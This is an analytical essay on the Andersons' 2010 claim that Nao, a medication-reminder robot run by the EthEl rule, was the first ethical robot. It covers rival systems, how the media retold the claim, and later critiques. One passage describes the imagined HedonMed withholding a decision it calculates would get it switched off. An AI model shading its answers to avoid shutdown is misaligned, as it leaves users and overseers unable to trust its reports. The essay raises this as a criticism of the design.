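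| Summary | "for the first time programmed a robot to act based on an ethical principle" |
| Caption | "the first robot to have been programmed with an ethical principle" |
| Timeline | "first robot whose behavior is guided by an ethical principle" |
| Heading | "the first ethical robot" |

Only the main text qualifies the claim with "to our knowledge". The qualification matters because nobody can check every robotics laboratory. Editors usually write a magazine's headings, captions and summaries, so the Andersons may not have chosen the bolder wording there.

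The heading also changes the claim. An "ethical robot" presumably behaves well, but a robot that relies on an ethical principle can still behave badly if the principle is wrong or is applied to bad figures, even if it was the first robot to use one.

The timeline is inaccurate and incomplete. It lists Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as proposing in the 1780s that ethics is computable, about two decades before Mill was born. Its last entry before Nao is the Andersons' own 2004 paper, and it omits two later projects that the main text discusses. The article's text on the Scientific American website keeps the hedged sentence but lacks the heading, summary and timeline, so online readers get a more cautious claim than readers of the print magazine.

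The Andersons had a reason to want attention, because they had argued in 2007 that researchers might keep public support for work on autonomous machines if they could convince people that ethical machines were possible. They deserve credit for hedging the main text at all, given that aim.

### The smaller claim of 2007

Three years earlier, the Andersons had written only that the EthEl software "minimally satisfies" Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, without claiming that it was the first of any kind.

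The 2010 demonstration added a robot, and the claim to be first depends on the word "robot". The claim would be false with "machine" in its place, because EthEl had already used the rule without a body.

### Rivals before 2010

The claim has four parts that one can check separately: Nao was a physical robot, it contained an explicit ethical principle, a program had learned that principle from cases, and the principle drove the robot's behaviour.

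The most serious rival is the "ethical governor" for military robots designed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In May 2009, Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* described him as in the first stages of developing it. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a working prototype in a technical report the same year.

The governor sits between a robot's control program and its weapons. When the control program proposes to fire, the governor checks a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of the mission. A single violation blocks the shot. If there is none, the governor checks whether the mission requires an attack. If so, it searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep the damage to bystanders and buildings within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

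Arkin and his colleagues tried this on an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control program ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

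The aircraft, the soldiers and the taxi existed only in a simulator called MissionLab, and the figures for the weapons were hypothetical. Arkin's team also wrote the prohibitions by hand, whereas the Andersons' program derived its rule from cases. The laws of war can still reasonably be counted as ethical principles, because they have a moral purpose. The governor's treatment of bystanders also draws on a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer's work on just war.

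Physical robots that gave reminders also existed before 2010. They included PaPeRo, the Japanese robot that had met hospital patients, and the mobile robot in the video that Michael Anderson criticised in 2008. In *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium*, he noted that the second robot promised to tell a woman when her favourite programme was starting, and he doubted that it could decide correctly if the promise conflicted with a more important duty. The accounts of the two robots don't suggest that either had a principle for such conflicts.

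Other researchers had written software that dealt with ethical cases. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, but the network did not produce an explicit principle or control a robot. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots should search the web for what most people consider acceptable, rather than follow an ethicist's principle.

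| System | Physical robot | Explicit ethical principle | Learned from cases | Principle drives behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx (2006) | No | Yes | Yes | No, a person decides |
| EthEl software (2007) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reminder robot in the 2008 video | Yes | No sign of one | No | No |
| Arkin's ethical governor (2009) | No, simulated | Yes | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Nao (2010) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

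Nao is the only system here with all four features, although only its rule was learned, and the Andersons set its timing by hand. The claim to be first therefore holds among physical robots that chose between actions using an explicit ethical principle, even counting those whose principle was not learned. If a simulated robot counts, Arkin's prototype was earlier than Nao.

A computer on a desk could have made Nao's decisions just as well, so a supporter of Arkin might argue that the robot's body shouldn't matter. But if software without a body counts, so does the Andersons' EthEl software of 2007, which is older than Arkin's prototype. The Andersons would still have been first, though with a program rather than a robot.

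Later roboticists seem to have accepted the claim in roughly this form. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield wrote that very few studies had implemented robot ethics, and they could name only two efforts, the Andersons' and their own. The earlier experiment by Winfield's group, published in 2014, used robots the size of ice-hockey pucks, one of which tried to stop the others from falling into a hole. A short list favored Vanderelst and Winfield, since their own work was on it, but they also had a professional reason to know of any rivals.

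In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner described progress on ethical military robots, including their own, and argued that robots for eldercare and childcare need moral standards too.

### Whether a rule can make a robot ethical

A different objection is that no robot with a rule in its code is an ethical robot, no matter when it was built. Wisniewski made this objection in *The mechanical ethical dilemma*, an article for the student newspaper *Excalibur*. She wrote that, on the Andersons' approach, working out the ethical value of an action is no different from completing any other input-output function. She asked whether important decisions should go to an "ethical calculator".

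As a description of EthEl this is accurate. A doctor enters five facts and a schedule comes out.

The Andersons had answered the objection in 2007 by distinguishing acting ethically from being morally responsible. They argued that an agent needs intentions and free will in some sense to be morally responsible for an action, and that it would be hard to show that a machine has either. But they thought an agent could do the right thing in a dilemma, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without being responsible for it. They also argued that a machine might take suffering into account without feeling anything, although a person who has never suffered may fail to notice it in others. They added that strong feelings often lead people to act badly.

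The first half of this reply is sound. If the doctor ought to be told at four o'clock about a dangerous refusal, then the machine should send the message at four, even if it has no idea what a doctor is. A richer inner life would not make up for a worse schedule.

The part of the claim about justification is weaker. The Andersons compared an explicit ethical agent to Kant's person who acts from duty, as opposed to one who merely does what duty requires. But Kant's distinction depends on the person's motive. A pill reminder that computes its answer from a rule has no better motive than one that looks it up in a table, and the Andersons' own reply depends on leaving motives out.

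It is also unclear how Nao could have justified its actions. If the woman with the antibiotic asked why it had just e-mailed her doctor, Nao could cite the harm clause, but a full explanation would have to add that the program now treats her refusal as less than fully autonomous because four hours have passed and the drug is important. She could fairly reply that her reasons had not changed since noon.

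Nobody reported that Nao gave any explanations. MedEthEx displayed a justification with its advice, but in the 2010 article the only robot that explains itself is the imaginary one with the television remote.

Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* gives a good example of why explanations matter. A robot walking a dog lets go of the lead to save a person in danger, then comes home without the dog. An explanation would reassure the owner and also help them tell a good decision from a malfunction that looks the same.

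The Andersons' method produced four clauses that a reader can derive by hand from four cases, so it is possible to see why the program arrived at each one. Jerry Kaplan, who taught artificial intelligence and ethics at Stanford, later objected that nobody can know why a program that learns its own ethical rules arrived at a particular one. That is a serious problem for many other learning systems.

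Moor's categories don't settle how far an ethical robot must be able to justify its judgments. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* summarises them by saying that explicit agents can reason about ethics, while full agents can make and justify moral judgments. On that summary, the Andersons were asking explicit agents for justification that Moor expected only of full agents such as human beings.

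Some researchers would rather avoid the word "ethical". The philosopher Daniel Estrada told the Great Bend Tribune that people who prefer the term "value alignment" don't care whether a machine is a moral agent, as long as its behavior fits human values. The Andersons could accept that view without changing EthEl.

Matthias Scheutz, who ran a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University, found the term "value alignment" too vague and was happy to speak of morality. He said robots had no sense of the norms people live by and were therefore likely to violate them. Nao is a fair example. If the woman had friends to lunch, the robot could walk in at one o'clock and announce her medication in front of them. Any visitor would see the problem, but the rule would give this reminder the usual score of −1.

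In 2007 the Andersons planned to test whether a machine deserved to be called ethical by comparing its decisions, and its reasons for them, with those of a trained ethicist facing the same dilemmas. They reported no such test of Nao in the 2010 article.

### How the university told the story

Most of the news coverage originated with the University of Connecticut. UConn Today reported on 8 November 2010 that the Andersons had accomplished "something that's never been done before" by programming a robot to behave ethically. That sentence left out the original claim's hedge and its reference to an ethical principle.

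This changed the meaning more than the writers probably realised. In the Andersons' 2007 terminology, a machine programmed to behave ethically is an implicit ethical agent, the kind they contrasted with EthEl. Such machines were already common. In the next paragraph of the story, Susan Anderson mentions cash machines as devices whose actions have ethical significance, and Moor uses the cash machine as an example of an implicit agent.

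The rest of the story is better because it names the correct duties, explains that ethicists supplied the cases, and quotes Michael Anderson's view that the research was at an early stage. It also describes the couple's plans for computers to learn ethics through dialogues with ethicists about dilemmas in particular settings.

Phys.org, a science news site, ran the UConn Today story the next day with the same opening. Its version lacks the line directing readers to *Scientific American*, which had printed the qualifier "to our knowledge". By 23 November, according to UConn Today, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, *The Boston Globe* and the *Hartford Courant* had all covered the work.

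On 9 November, the robotics blogger Damir Beciri also used the university's text, in *Nao robot used by researchers to implement machine ethics* (Beciri, 2010). Beciri improved on it by leaving out the claim that nobody had done this before. But where the university had written that the learned principle let the robot decide how often to give reminders, Beciri wrote that it could lead to more natural human-robot interaction. The Andersons had not claimed that. Their rule determines when the robot should speak and does not affect how natural it sounds.

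### Discovery News and the off switch

Discovery News published *Robot Makes Ethical Decisions* on 10 November 2010. Stanford University's reading list *Further Reading* credits it to Tracy Staedter. The opening, which a blogger copied out, begins with machines that shoot at military targets, hand out cash, drive cars and deliver medication. Staedter wrote that we would expect people doing these jobs to follow moral guidelines. The report is one of the more careful ones, because its opening does not describe Nao as a first of any kind and Staedter also acknowledged there that robots can't yet think and act of their own accord.

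DNA India's *This robot makes the ethical choice* (2010), which cites Discovery News, dropped the caution. It reported that the robot "makes morally sound decisions" and that the Andersons had created it. The Andersons had not created the robot, and they had produced no evidence about how sound its decisions were outside a small set of cases.

DNA India also wrote that the robot tells the doctor after the patient has said no "a few times", which is the fixed timer the Andersons had argued against.

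The same short report pointed out that the patient could simply switch the robot off, a problem the longer reports missed. An off switch protects her autonomy better than any clause in the rule, but it also makes it unclear what it means when no e-mail arrives. A doctor who expects to hear about serious refusals may take this as good news when the robot has in fact been switched off.

### The trade sites and their readers

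The trade sites were more cautious about the claim to be first than the magazine, whose heading had announced an ethical robot as an achievement. AZoRobotics wrote of "attempts" to create one, and Sharkles, summarising *The Boston Globe*, wrote that the team hoped to build one.

They were less restrained about what Nao would do. Both wrote that the robot might "insist" when a patient was at serious risk, a strong word for repeating a reminder and sending an e-mail, which is what Nao could do. One of Sharkles's readers called the project "the ultimate in nannyism." The same reader later added that programming had a long way to go before a robot could "force" a patient to take medicine, though the Andersons never proposed force.

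Another reader asked who decides that a patient is at serious risk, and suspected it would be the drug company. In EthEl's case it is the overseer, usually the patient's own doctor. But the same reader also made one of the best criticisms in the coverage, which was that every medicine has side effects some people find unacceptable. If three patients in a hundred react badly to a drug, nobody knows in advance who they will be. A patient who takes it learns how she herself reacts, which nobody could have worked out from the general figure.

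None of the overseer's five entries covers the harm of taking a medicine. A doctor could enter a lower benefit to allow for side effects, but that would adjust only for the average patient.

Ubergizmo did not call Nao the first ethical robot either. The machine learning had finished before the rule was installed, but the site reported that a machine-learning algorithm determines the robot's course of action, which suggests that the robot learns as it works. Science News Explores later gave a similar impression when it wrote that Nao can "learn to do the right thing".

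### The imagined day in the care home

Much of the confusion came from two scenes the Andersons had made up. In one, residents quarrel over the television remote, and the robot explains to the one who loses that she watched her favourite show the day before.

The Andersons called this scenario theoretical, but added that their robot could make "similar decisions". The similarity is slight, because to settle the quarrel a robot has to compare two people's claims, remember what happened yesterday and have a duty of fairness, and Nao's task required none of these.

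The second scene follows an imagined EthEl through a day of rounds in the care home. Once her batteries are full, her duty to do good outweighs her duty to maintain herself, and when a resident is in distress, her duty to prevent harm comes first.

The story is a clear and rather charming illustration of how different duties take priority at different times. But the resident who is due his medicine at ten o'clock does not refuse it, and EthEl "gives him his medication". Respect for autonomy, the duty that made the real system interesting, plays no part in the day. The imagined robot can do far more than Nao could, but it never faces the one dilemma that Nao's rule was meant to resolve.

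*Ethical calculus*, a blog post of 8 October 2010, introduces EthEl as a robot "of the Nao family" with a duty to maintain itself. It wrongly describes EthEl as apparently the first *machine* with ethical principles, since the Andersons' own earlier programs also had them. The post also wrongly supposes that the couple drew on Bentham and Mill and then added a principle of justice. They had rejected that approach, and the principle of justice came from the magazine's illustration.

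Wisniewski made the same mistake in her student newspaper. She listed fairness as one of the robot's three basic precepts and then had to fit the patient's right to refuse under it, so in her account the Nao calculates how fair it is to let the patient choose. Someone looking at the picture could reasonably have guessed this. Franz, a software company, published the quarrel over the remote directly after the claim to be first, without the Andersons' warning. Its page repeats the wording of the magazine's caption and summary almost exactly but leaves out the hedged sentence from the main text.

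Despite these errors, the *Ethical calculus* post contains a serious objection. Aristotle thought that the hard part of ethics is knowing how to apply principles, not knowing what they are. This takes practical wisdom, which people acquire by imitating the few who have it. EthEl learned from ethicists' judgments, which the Andersons might call a form of imitation, but it copied only the last step, from duty levels to a decision. Practical wisdom would lie mostly in setting those levels, by recognising that one man's refusal comes from fear and another's from conviction. The program left that task to people or replaced it with a formula.

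*Computing Virtue and Vice*, another blog post, published on a philosophy blog on 20 October 2010, describes only what Nao actually did with medication. The blogger was impressed, but called the ethical code "simplistic" and the task relatively easy, and expected that robots wouldn't need anything more complicated for at least a decade. The post makes one error when it lists the probability of harm among the robot's considerations, because EthEl had no entry for probability.

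### The claim in later years

By 2014 the magazine's heading had become the usual description. In *'Roboethics' Not Science Fiction Anymore*, published in the Canadian online magazine *The Tyee*, Sasagawa (2014) wrote that the Andersons had programmed "what they called the first ethical robot". She was sensible to attribute the claim to them, but other parts of her account are less careful. She described the algorithm as based on the "sum" of the right decisions in different scenarios, although the program searched for a rule that fitted those decisions and did not add them up. She also wrote that Nao had "agency" to decide whether to remind a patient, whereas in EthEl's method the doctor ordered the first reminder and the rule governed only what came after.

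Sasagawa's report included a critic, unlike most of the earlier ones. AJung Moon, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, doubted that a robot could make the right decision on its own, because people do not fully agree on what the right decision is. She thought a robot should consult the people involved.

Moon had studied a robot that has to share a lift with a person. She and her colleagues gave people 12 scenarios, varying whether the robot's mail was urgent and whether the person was carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair, and asked them to rank the robot's possible actions. When a robot with urgent mail met someone in a wheelchair, they ranked talking to the person as the most appropriate action. For instance, the robot could ask whether the person was in a hurry and, if so, wait for the next lift.

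Nao eventually consults the doctor, but Moon's approach would have it ask the patient first. "Why don't you want it?" is an obvious question to ask at noon, and a doctor would learn more from the answer than from four hours of waiting.

A newspaper feature from about 2018, which ran in the Great Bend Tribune, made the strongest claim. It said Nao "had become the world's first ethical robot", although it attributed this to the Andersons. The qualifier "to our knowledge" was again missing, and the word "world's" had been added.

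In the feature, Nao becomes the first ethical robot only after the couple work with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, a partnership that probably belongs to their later work. Michael Anderson's remark to the newspaper also fits the later robot better. He said the robot used the principle to work out the right thing to do every hundredth of a second, while the EthEl software had checked every five minutes.

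The feature did include a sceptic, Wendell Wallach, who chaired a technology and ethics group at Yale and complained that there was too much hype about what current machines could do. He was speaking about robots in general, and the newspaper did not ask him about the words "world's first".

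## How narrow the task was, and what critics made of it

Before EthEl made any decision, the Andersons had settled most of what it could take into account. The table lists each choice they made, along with an ordinary event involving the woman with the antibiotic that the published method cannot represent.

| What the Andersons fixed | An event the method leaves out |
|---|---|
| One type of dilemma, a refusal of medicine that is due | She asks for a painkiller two hours early |
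| Three duties | A nurse has promised her not to tell her son, who is the overseer |
| Two actions compared at a time | She would take the tablet with some food, if anyone offered it |
| A competent patient | The infection makes her confused by mid-afternoon |
| Harm and benefit entered by a person beforehand | She comes out in a rash after the first tablet |
| Refusals that all count alike | She explains that the tablet makes her sick |
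| One patient | The man in the next room falls over |

The rash is probably the most serious of these. It may be an allergic reaction, in which case another tablet could hurt her and her doctor should hear about it at once. EthEl would keep reminding her to take the drug and would not contact the doctor until four o'clock. Confusion also calls for an earlier message, but the program never checks whether she is still competent, so it treats a confused answer at three o'clock the same as a clear one.

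The Andersons could have extended the method by adding a duty, or more levels of an existing duty, whenever two ethically different cases were represented by the same numbers. They saw this as an advantage, but each addition multiplies the number of cases. The doctor's dilemma has 18. Adding a duty to keep promises, with three levels, would make 54, and adding privacy, also with three levels, would make 162. The learning program would need answers to only some of these, but someone would have to check many of the others before trusting the rule with a patient.

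### Three actions in a circle

Adding actions causes a different problem. A robot with several options could compare them in pairs and choose the one that beats all the others, but under the learned rule there may be no such action.

Suppose a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. Telling the doctor would probably prevent severe harm, another reminder would probably make no difference, and leaving her alone would probably lead to severe harm. The autonomy levels below are the ones the Andersons used for notifying the doctor immediately, reminding the patient, and accepting such a refusal.

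| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Remind | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave her alone | −2 | 0 | +1 |

The rule ranks the three actions in a cycle, so whichever one the robot picks, another ranks above it. Under the harm clause, notifying ranks above reminding, with differentials of (2, 0, −1), and reminding ranks above leaving her alone, with (2, 0, −2). But leaving her alone ranks above notifying, because the differentials are (−4, 0, 3) and the full-autonomy clause requires only a 3 on autonomy. That clause came from a fully autonomous refusal, but it tests only the difference between two actions, and here the low autonomy score for notifying brings that difference up to 3.

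EthEl avoids the circle because it makes its two comparisons separately and never ranks all three actions. This is good enough for a reminder program, but a robot that also fetched drinks and looked for nurses would have many more options to rank. The Andersons were right that such a robot would need a more complicated principle.

### The defence of narrow domains

The Andersons acknowledged many of these limits. In Scientific American they called their results preliminary and said the study of machine ethics was only beginning. In 2007 they had listed problems that researchers still had to solve, including how to make decisions with incomplete or uncertain knowledge. They also mentioned a common criticism of their work, that such a simple way of describing dilemmas might not be enough in other domains.

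The Andersons also defended the narrowness. Nobody has produced a general set of ethical principles that everyone accepts, and Susan Anderson told UConn Today that there was no agreement about which ones to program into machines. But a machine usually works in one limited domain, and the Andersons thought that in many such domains most ethicists would agree about particular situations, even while they disagreed about theory. Where ethicists did not agree, the Andersons wanted machines to make no autonomous decisions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later added that there is likely to be less disagreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other.

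It is sensible to automate tasks on which different ethical theories agree. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian can both want a machine to remind a forgetful man to take his heart tablets.

Refused medication fits the policy less well. The Andersons assumed agreement on cases in which a doctor is deciding whether to have another conversation. EthEl has to decide when to report a patient who refuses, and ethicists disagree about that. Hooker and Kim don't think the report violates the patient's autonomy, while Draper and Sorell think a robot should not normally report on its user without her permission.

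The Andersons' own principle also changed. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, sets out a later version, which has three clauses instead of four. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- its differential on nonmaleficence is at least 1;
- its differential on beneficence is at least 3;
- its differentials on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are at least −1, −3 and −1.

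The first two clauses correspond to the old harm and benefit clauses but no longer set a minimum for autonomy. For the religious man with the fatal infection, the differentials for challenging his refusal are (4, 4, −3). The 2006 rule favours accepting his refusal, whereas the later rule favours challenging it. The later rule also matches the magazine's 2010 wording, which suggests the Andersons did not omit the autonomy condition merely to save words.

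Perhaps ethicists would judge a robot's message differently from a doctor's second attempt at persuasion, and each rule is right in its own domain. But then the agreement about the doctor does not apply to reminders, for which EthEl used the doctor's rule.

The 2018 argument about how machines ought to treat us doesn't help much here either. One reason to believe it is that a machine has no interests that compete with ours, which removes a common source of dispute between people. But when a patient refuses medicine, the conflict is between her own health and her own right to decide.

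EthEl also cannot avoid the dispute by handing the decision to a human being, because contacting a human being is the disputed action. Handing over the decision is the natural fallback for most machines, and it would suit a robot that could not decide which resident should have the television remote.

### A machine that counts only welfare

Two ethicists, Lucas and Comstock, accept the Andersons' aim but not their moral theory. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* they argue that human agents have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties. To satisfice is to settle for a good enough result instead of holding out for the best. HedonMed, their imagined program, would therefore have one duty instead of EthEl's three.

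They expect the objection that welfare can't be measured in numbers, and reply that any ethical program faces this difficulty, including one based on Ross's ethics. They compare it to a doctor asking a patient to rate her pain from 1 to 10. The question is annoying and the patient has little basis for an answer, but with some urging she usually gives a number or a range.

Lucas and Comstock claim that HedonMed, their satisficing machine, would reach the same verdict as a duty-based one in the Andersons' case. This agreement is not very impressive, because HedonMed's starting values would reflect the same expert judgments, and any theory can match a set of verdicts if its programmer begins with them.

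But a machine could reproduce EthEl's behaviour from welfare alone, without copying any verdicts. It would keep a running figure for what the patient has lost since the dose was due. If the maximum harm is greater than the maximum benefit, the figure is the harm so far. Otherwise, it is the average of the harm and the lost benefit. The machine would accept any loss below one point and contact the overseer when the loss reaches one.

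If a medicine prevents considerable harm over six hours, the loss grows by two points in that time and reaches one point after three hours, when EthEl sends its message. When some harm and considerable benefit are at stake, the average loss reaches one and a half points over six hours, so EthEl sends the message after four. When only some benefit is at stake, the loss never exceeds half a point, so EthEl doesn't notify the overseer. The other six-hour cases match too.

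The welfare machine even matches EthEl's reminders. When EthEl would give four reminders, the welfare machine gives one each time the patient loses another quarter of a point, which is every 45 minutes when the harm is considerable.

The formula for the loss is odd, but it is the Andersons' own formula for the change in autonomy, renamed. Someone watching the two machines through all the six-hour cases could not tell which one was programmed with a duty to respect autonomy. EthEl's behaviour in those cases therefore can't support Ross's theory over a theory of welfare.

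The theories do lead to different answers in the case of the religious man. Another conversation would do him little harm and might save his life, so a machine designed to promote welfare would probably send the doctor back, unless it gave enormous weight to his distress at being asked again. Under the Andersons' rule, the doctor accepts his refusal. His case could count in favour of the duties, but only for someone who already shares the ethicists' judgment about it. EthEl could not use this difference, because it receives no information about why a patient refuses.

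The problems that led Anderson and Anderson to reject utilitarianism do not arise in EthEl's task either. The program has no record of anyone's past behaviour, so its decisions cannot depend on what people deserve, and it has only one patient, so no decision involves sacrificing her for somebody else.

Hooker and Kim think the Andersons' treatment of autonomy works only because there is one patient. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager, sending her to prison to please the media and raise the share price. They argue that if ten thousand people each gain a point, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to protect her. This misreads the rule, which does not add up the duties and uses a scale that stops at 2. With an autonomy differential of 3 or more, the full-autonomy clause would protect the manager however many shareholders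 there were. But Hooker and Kim are right that a task with one patient does not test this.

The best defense of the Andersons' approach is that separate duties make a decision easier to explain. If the woman asks why the machine contacted her doctor, a program with three duties can show her how it scored her refusal and what outweighed it, and she can dispute either part. A single welfare total doesn't show how much her refusal counted. Anderson and colleagues also value explicit principles because they can be used to justify what a machine does.

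Lucas and Comstock also require a machine to explain its decisions with reasons that no reasonable and informed person could reject. Their design makes this harder in one respect, because HedonMed would consider how people are likely to react to its decisions. If it calculated that a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch HedonMed off, it would have a decisive reason not to return that decision. A patient could then never be sure that the answer she got was the one the calculation supported.

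Still, ease of explanation is a reason to build a program with separate duties, and a utilitarian could accept that reason. Lucas and Comstock nearly accept it. They concede that the technology for HedonMed doesn't exist, and until it does, they would give machines practical rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. They would keep these rules only as long as following them led to good results, whereas Ross thought his duties were as self-evident as the axioms of geometry. The disagreement would make little difference to a pill reminder built today.

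### Misselhorn's case for asking the patient

EthEl and HedonMed both start from the judgments of experts, which Misselhorn thinks is the wrong starting point for the care of old people. Ross had relied on the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, and the Andersons narrowed this group to ethicists. Misselhorn doubts that anyone can say what makes someone an expert in ethics, or why an expert's view should bind others.

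The 2024 article supports this with what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, which are reasons why careful people reach different moral conclusions. The evidence may be complicated, for example, or people may agree on what matters but weigh it differently. The conclusion is that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right has special weight when the consequences fall mainly on themselves, as when someone refuses an antibiotic for an infection that is not contagious. Neither Rawls nor Misselhorn concludes that every answer is as good as any other.

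Even if every ethicist agreed about when to report the woman, Misselhorn would call it paternalism to decide without involving her. The Andersons later gave public opinion some weight by using crowd-sourced data, but in Misselhorn's view that only adds the majority's opinion to the experts'.

Misselhorn also finds the three duties too coarse and the task of reminding patients about medicine "very narrow". Beneficence combines physical health with psychological wellbeing, and it is unclear where dignity, privacy, company or simple enjoyment would fit. If a woman skips a tablet that makes her drowsy because her granddaughter is coming to lunch, she gives up a little health for an afternoon of good company, but EthEl would record only the lost benefit.

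The remaining objection is to the top-down design, in which a machine applies a fixed principle to each case. The Andersons' program learned its principle from examples, but then applied the same principle to every patient. Misselhorn does not think this is wrong for all machines, and expects a self-driving car to need a different approach from a care robot. But a care robot in a private home looks after one person, and old people differ in how they rank health, privacy and independence.

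A purely bottom-up machine, which would learn from examples without any principles, could adapt to such differences. Misselhorn rejects it because its behaviour would be hard to predict and explain, which could put patients at risk. The proposed hybrid has a fixed list of values and learns how much each one matters to its user. The list would come from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need to be able to do to flourish, such as staying healthy and forming their own idea of a good life. Researchers would interview old people about which of these values matter to them in care, then write scenarios that the machine would use to build each user's profile.

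Misselhorn discusses a well-known difficulty with asking people what they want. An old man who feels useless may say that he does not deserve treatment, and a machine that simply recorded this would make his situation worse. Misselhorn wants researchers to discuss such views with people in interviews and focus groups, instead of letting experts overrule them.

The hybrid would serve people with unusual but settled values better than EthEl does, but it would help less with individual refusals. A woman who ranks health above independence may still refuse today's tablet because yesterday's made her sick, and the system would then remind her more often because of her profile. Misselhorn's safeguard lets users override the machine at any time, so the machine would eventually accept every refusal, including one from a man with an irrational fear of medicines. That may be the right policy in someone's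 own home, but it gives up the distinction between kinds of refusal that the Andersons based their rule on.

This design doesn't account for confused patients either. Misselhorn intends it for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, and expects most of them to need help setting it up.

### A later adviser with twenty inputs

METHAD, a program from 2022 that advises on ethical dilemmas in hospitals, uses the same medical principles as the Andersons' systems. Its designers called the Andersons' work pioneering and knew of no other attempt to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics. But they noted that it had never got beyond an early prototype and that it handled only one type of dilemma, although an updated version added medication reminders. They also considered the original type of dilemma one of the less controversial ones, because the law already protects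 a competent patient's right to refuse treatment.

METHAD has 20 inputs, compared with EthEl's five. METHAD's inputs include how likely a treatment is to help or harm, how willing the patient is to take the risk, and how capable she is of deciding, on a four-step scale. METHAD can therefore represent possible side effects and impaired competence, which EthEl cannot. Like EthEl, it leaves out justice, and its designers do not intend it to work without supervision.

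METHAD passes its inputs through a network of weighted connections. Its designers chose this over the Andersons' method of learning logical rules. Such rules deal in true and false values, and the designers expected the list to become long and convoluted once many factors interacted. They trained the network on only 69 cases. It agreed with the ethicists' judgments in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the cases held back for testing.

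METHAD performed poorly when competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. It scores each treatment from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as approval. In these cases its scores were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, and the largest errors were enough to turn a clear rejection into an approval. Its designers had to add more training cases in which autonomy was decisive.

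The Andersons' rule gets every fully autonomous refusal in the doctor's dilemma right because it has a clause covering full autonomy. A narrow system can be very reliable on the one question it covers, as long as someone has already determined that the refusal is fully autonomous.

### The tests nobody reported

In their accounts of EthEl and the 2010 Nao demonstration, the Andersons report no patient trial, user study, error rate or measured comparison with a plain timer. The 14 correct answers came from the doctor's dilemma, so they tested the rule but not the timing of reminders. METHAD's designers, by contrast, published how often their program disagreed with ethicists.

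The Andersons could easily have compared EthEl with an hourly timer. They could have given a few doctors a list of medicines, asked how soon they would want to hear about a refusal of each one, and checked whether EthEl or the timer came closer to their answers. This would have needed no robot or patients. The result might well have favoured EthEl, since the doctors would presumably not have named the same time for every drug.

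An error rate is harder to define. A reminder to take a tablet the patient has already swallowed is clearly an error, but it is a matter of judgment whether a reminder at four o'clock is an error when one doctor wanted it at two and another did not want it at all. A user study could have shown what can't be calculated, such as how many people switch the machine off after the third reminder.

The Andersons later tested their approach with ethicists, but using a different program. *GenEth* describes a system that works out principles for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists. In the test, ethicists agreed with its judgment on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This test was more demanding than the one with 14 cases, and the 17 disagreements make it more informative. But it dealt with judgments about described cases and did not involve patients living with a machine.

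The Andersons' critics proposed alternatives that had been tested even less. HedonMed was imaginary, and nobody had yet carried out the steps for building the hybrid when Misselhorn described them in 2019.

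## What later robots and studies did with refused medication

The Andersons kept using a Nao after 2010. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they developed a version that also managed its own battery, interacted with patients and detected when someone had not moved for a long time. Reporting a patient to an overseer was now one of six things the robot could do.

### Six actions and seven duties

EthEl made two separate comparisons, whereas the later robot ranked all its actions together. This robot could charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with her, warn her, notify the overseer or look for a task. Its program scored each action on seven duties, using ten perceptions, including a low battery, a reminder that was due, a refusal and an ignored warning. It then used a learned principle to pick the best action.

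Anderson and colleagues showed the scores for one such moment in their 2017 slides. The table leaves out three duties (avoiding harm, keeping in contact with the patient and preventing immobility) because every action scored 0 on them.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Look for a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
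| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A reminder is presumably due at this moment, because reminding is the only action that keeps a commitment. The principle selects it.

Reminding scores two points higher than engaging on commitments and the same on everything else, so any sensible rule would rank it higher. The comparison with charging is closer, because reminding scores two points higher on commitments but two points lower on readiness. Compared with looking for a task, reminding scores two points higher on commitments and two points lower on doing good.

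The scores for reminding, charging and looking for a task each total −1, so an unweighted sum cannot choose between them. The principle must therefore rank keeping a commitment above an equal gain in readiness or in doing good. A weighted sum could produce the same ranking if commitments had the largest weight, so this case does not show that the robot needed a rule with clauses.

Warning the patient and notifying the overseer differ only in how they affect her autonomy, so a robot choosing between them would warn her first.

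EthEl had no warnings, and by the time it sent a message, it scored the message no worse than a reminder. The later table treats a due reminder as no intrusion and keeps notifying one point worse than warning. A warning could be an improvement for the woman with the antibiotic. If she knew that her doctor was about to hear of the refusal, she could take the tablet or phone the doctor herself to explain.

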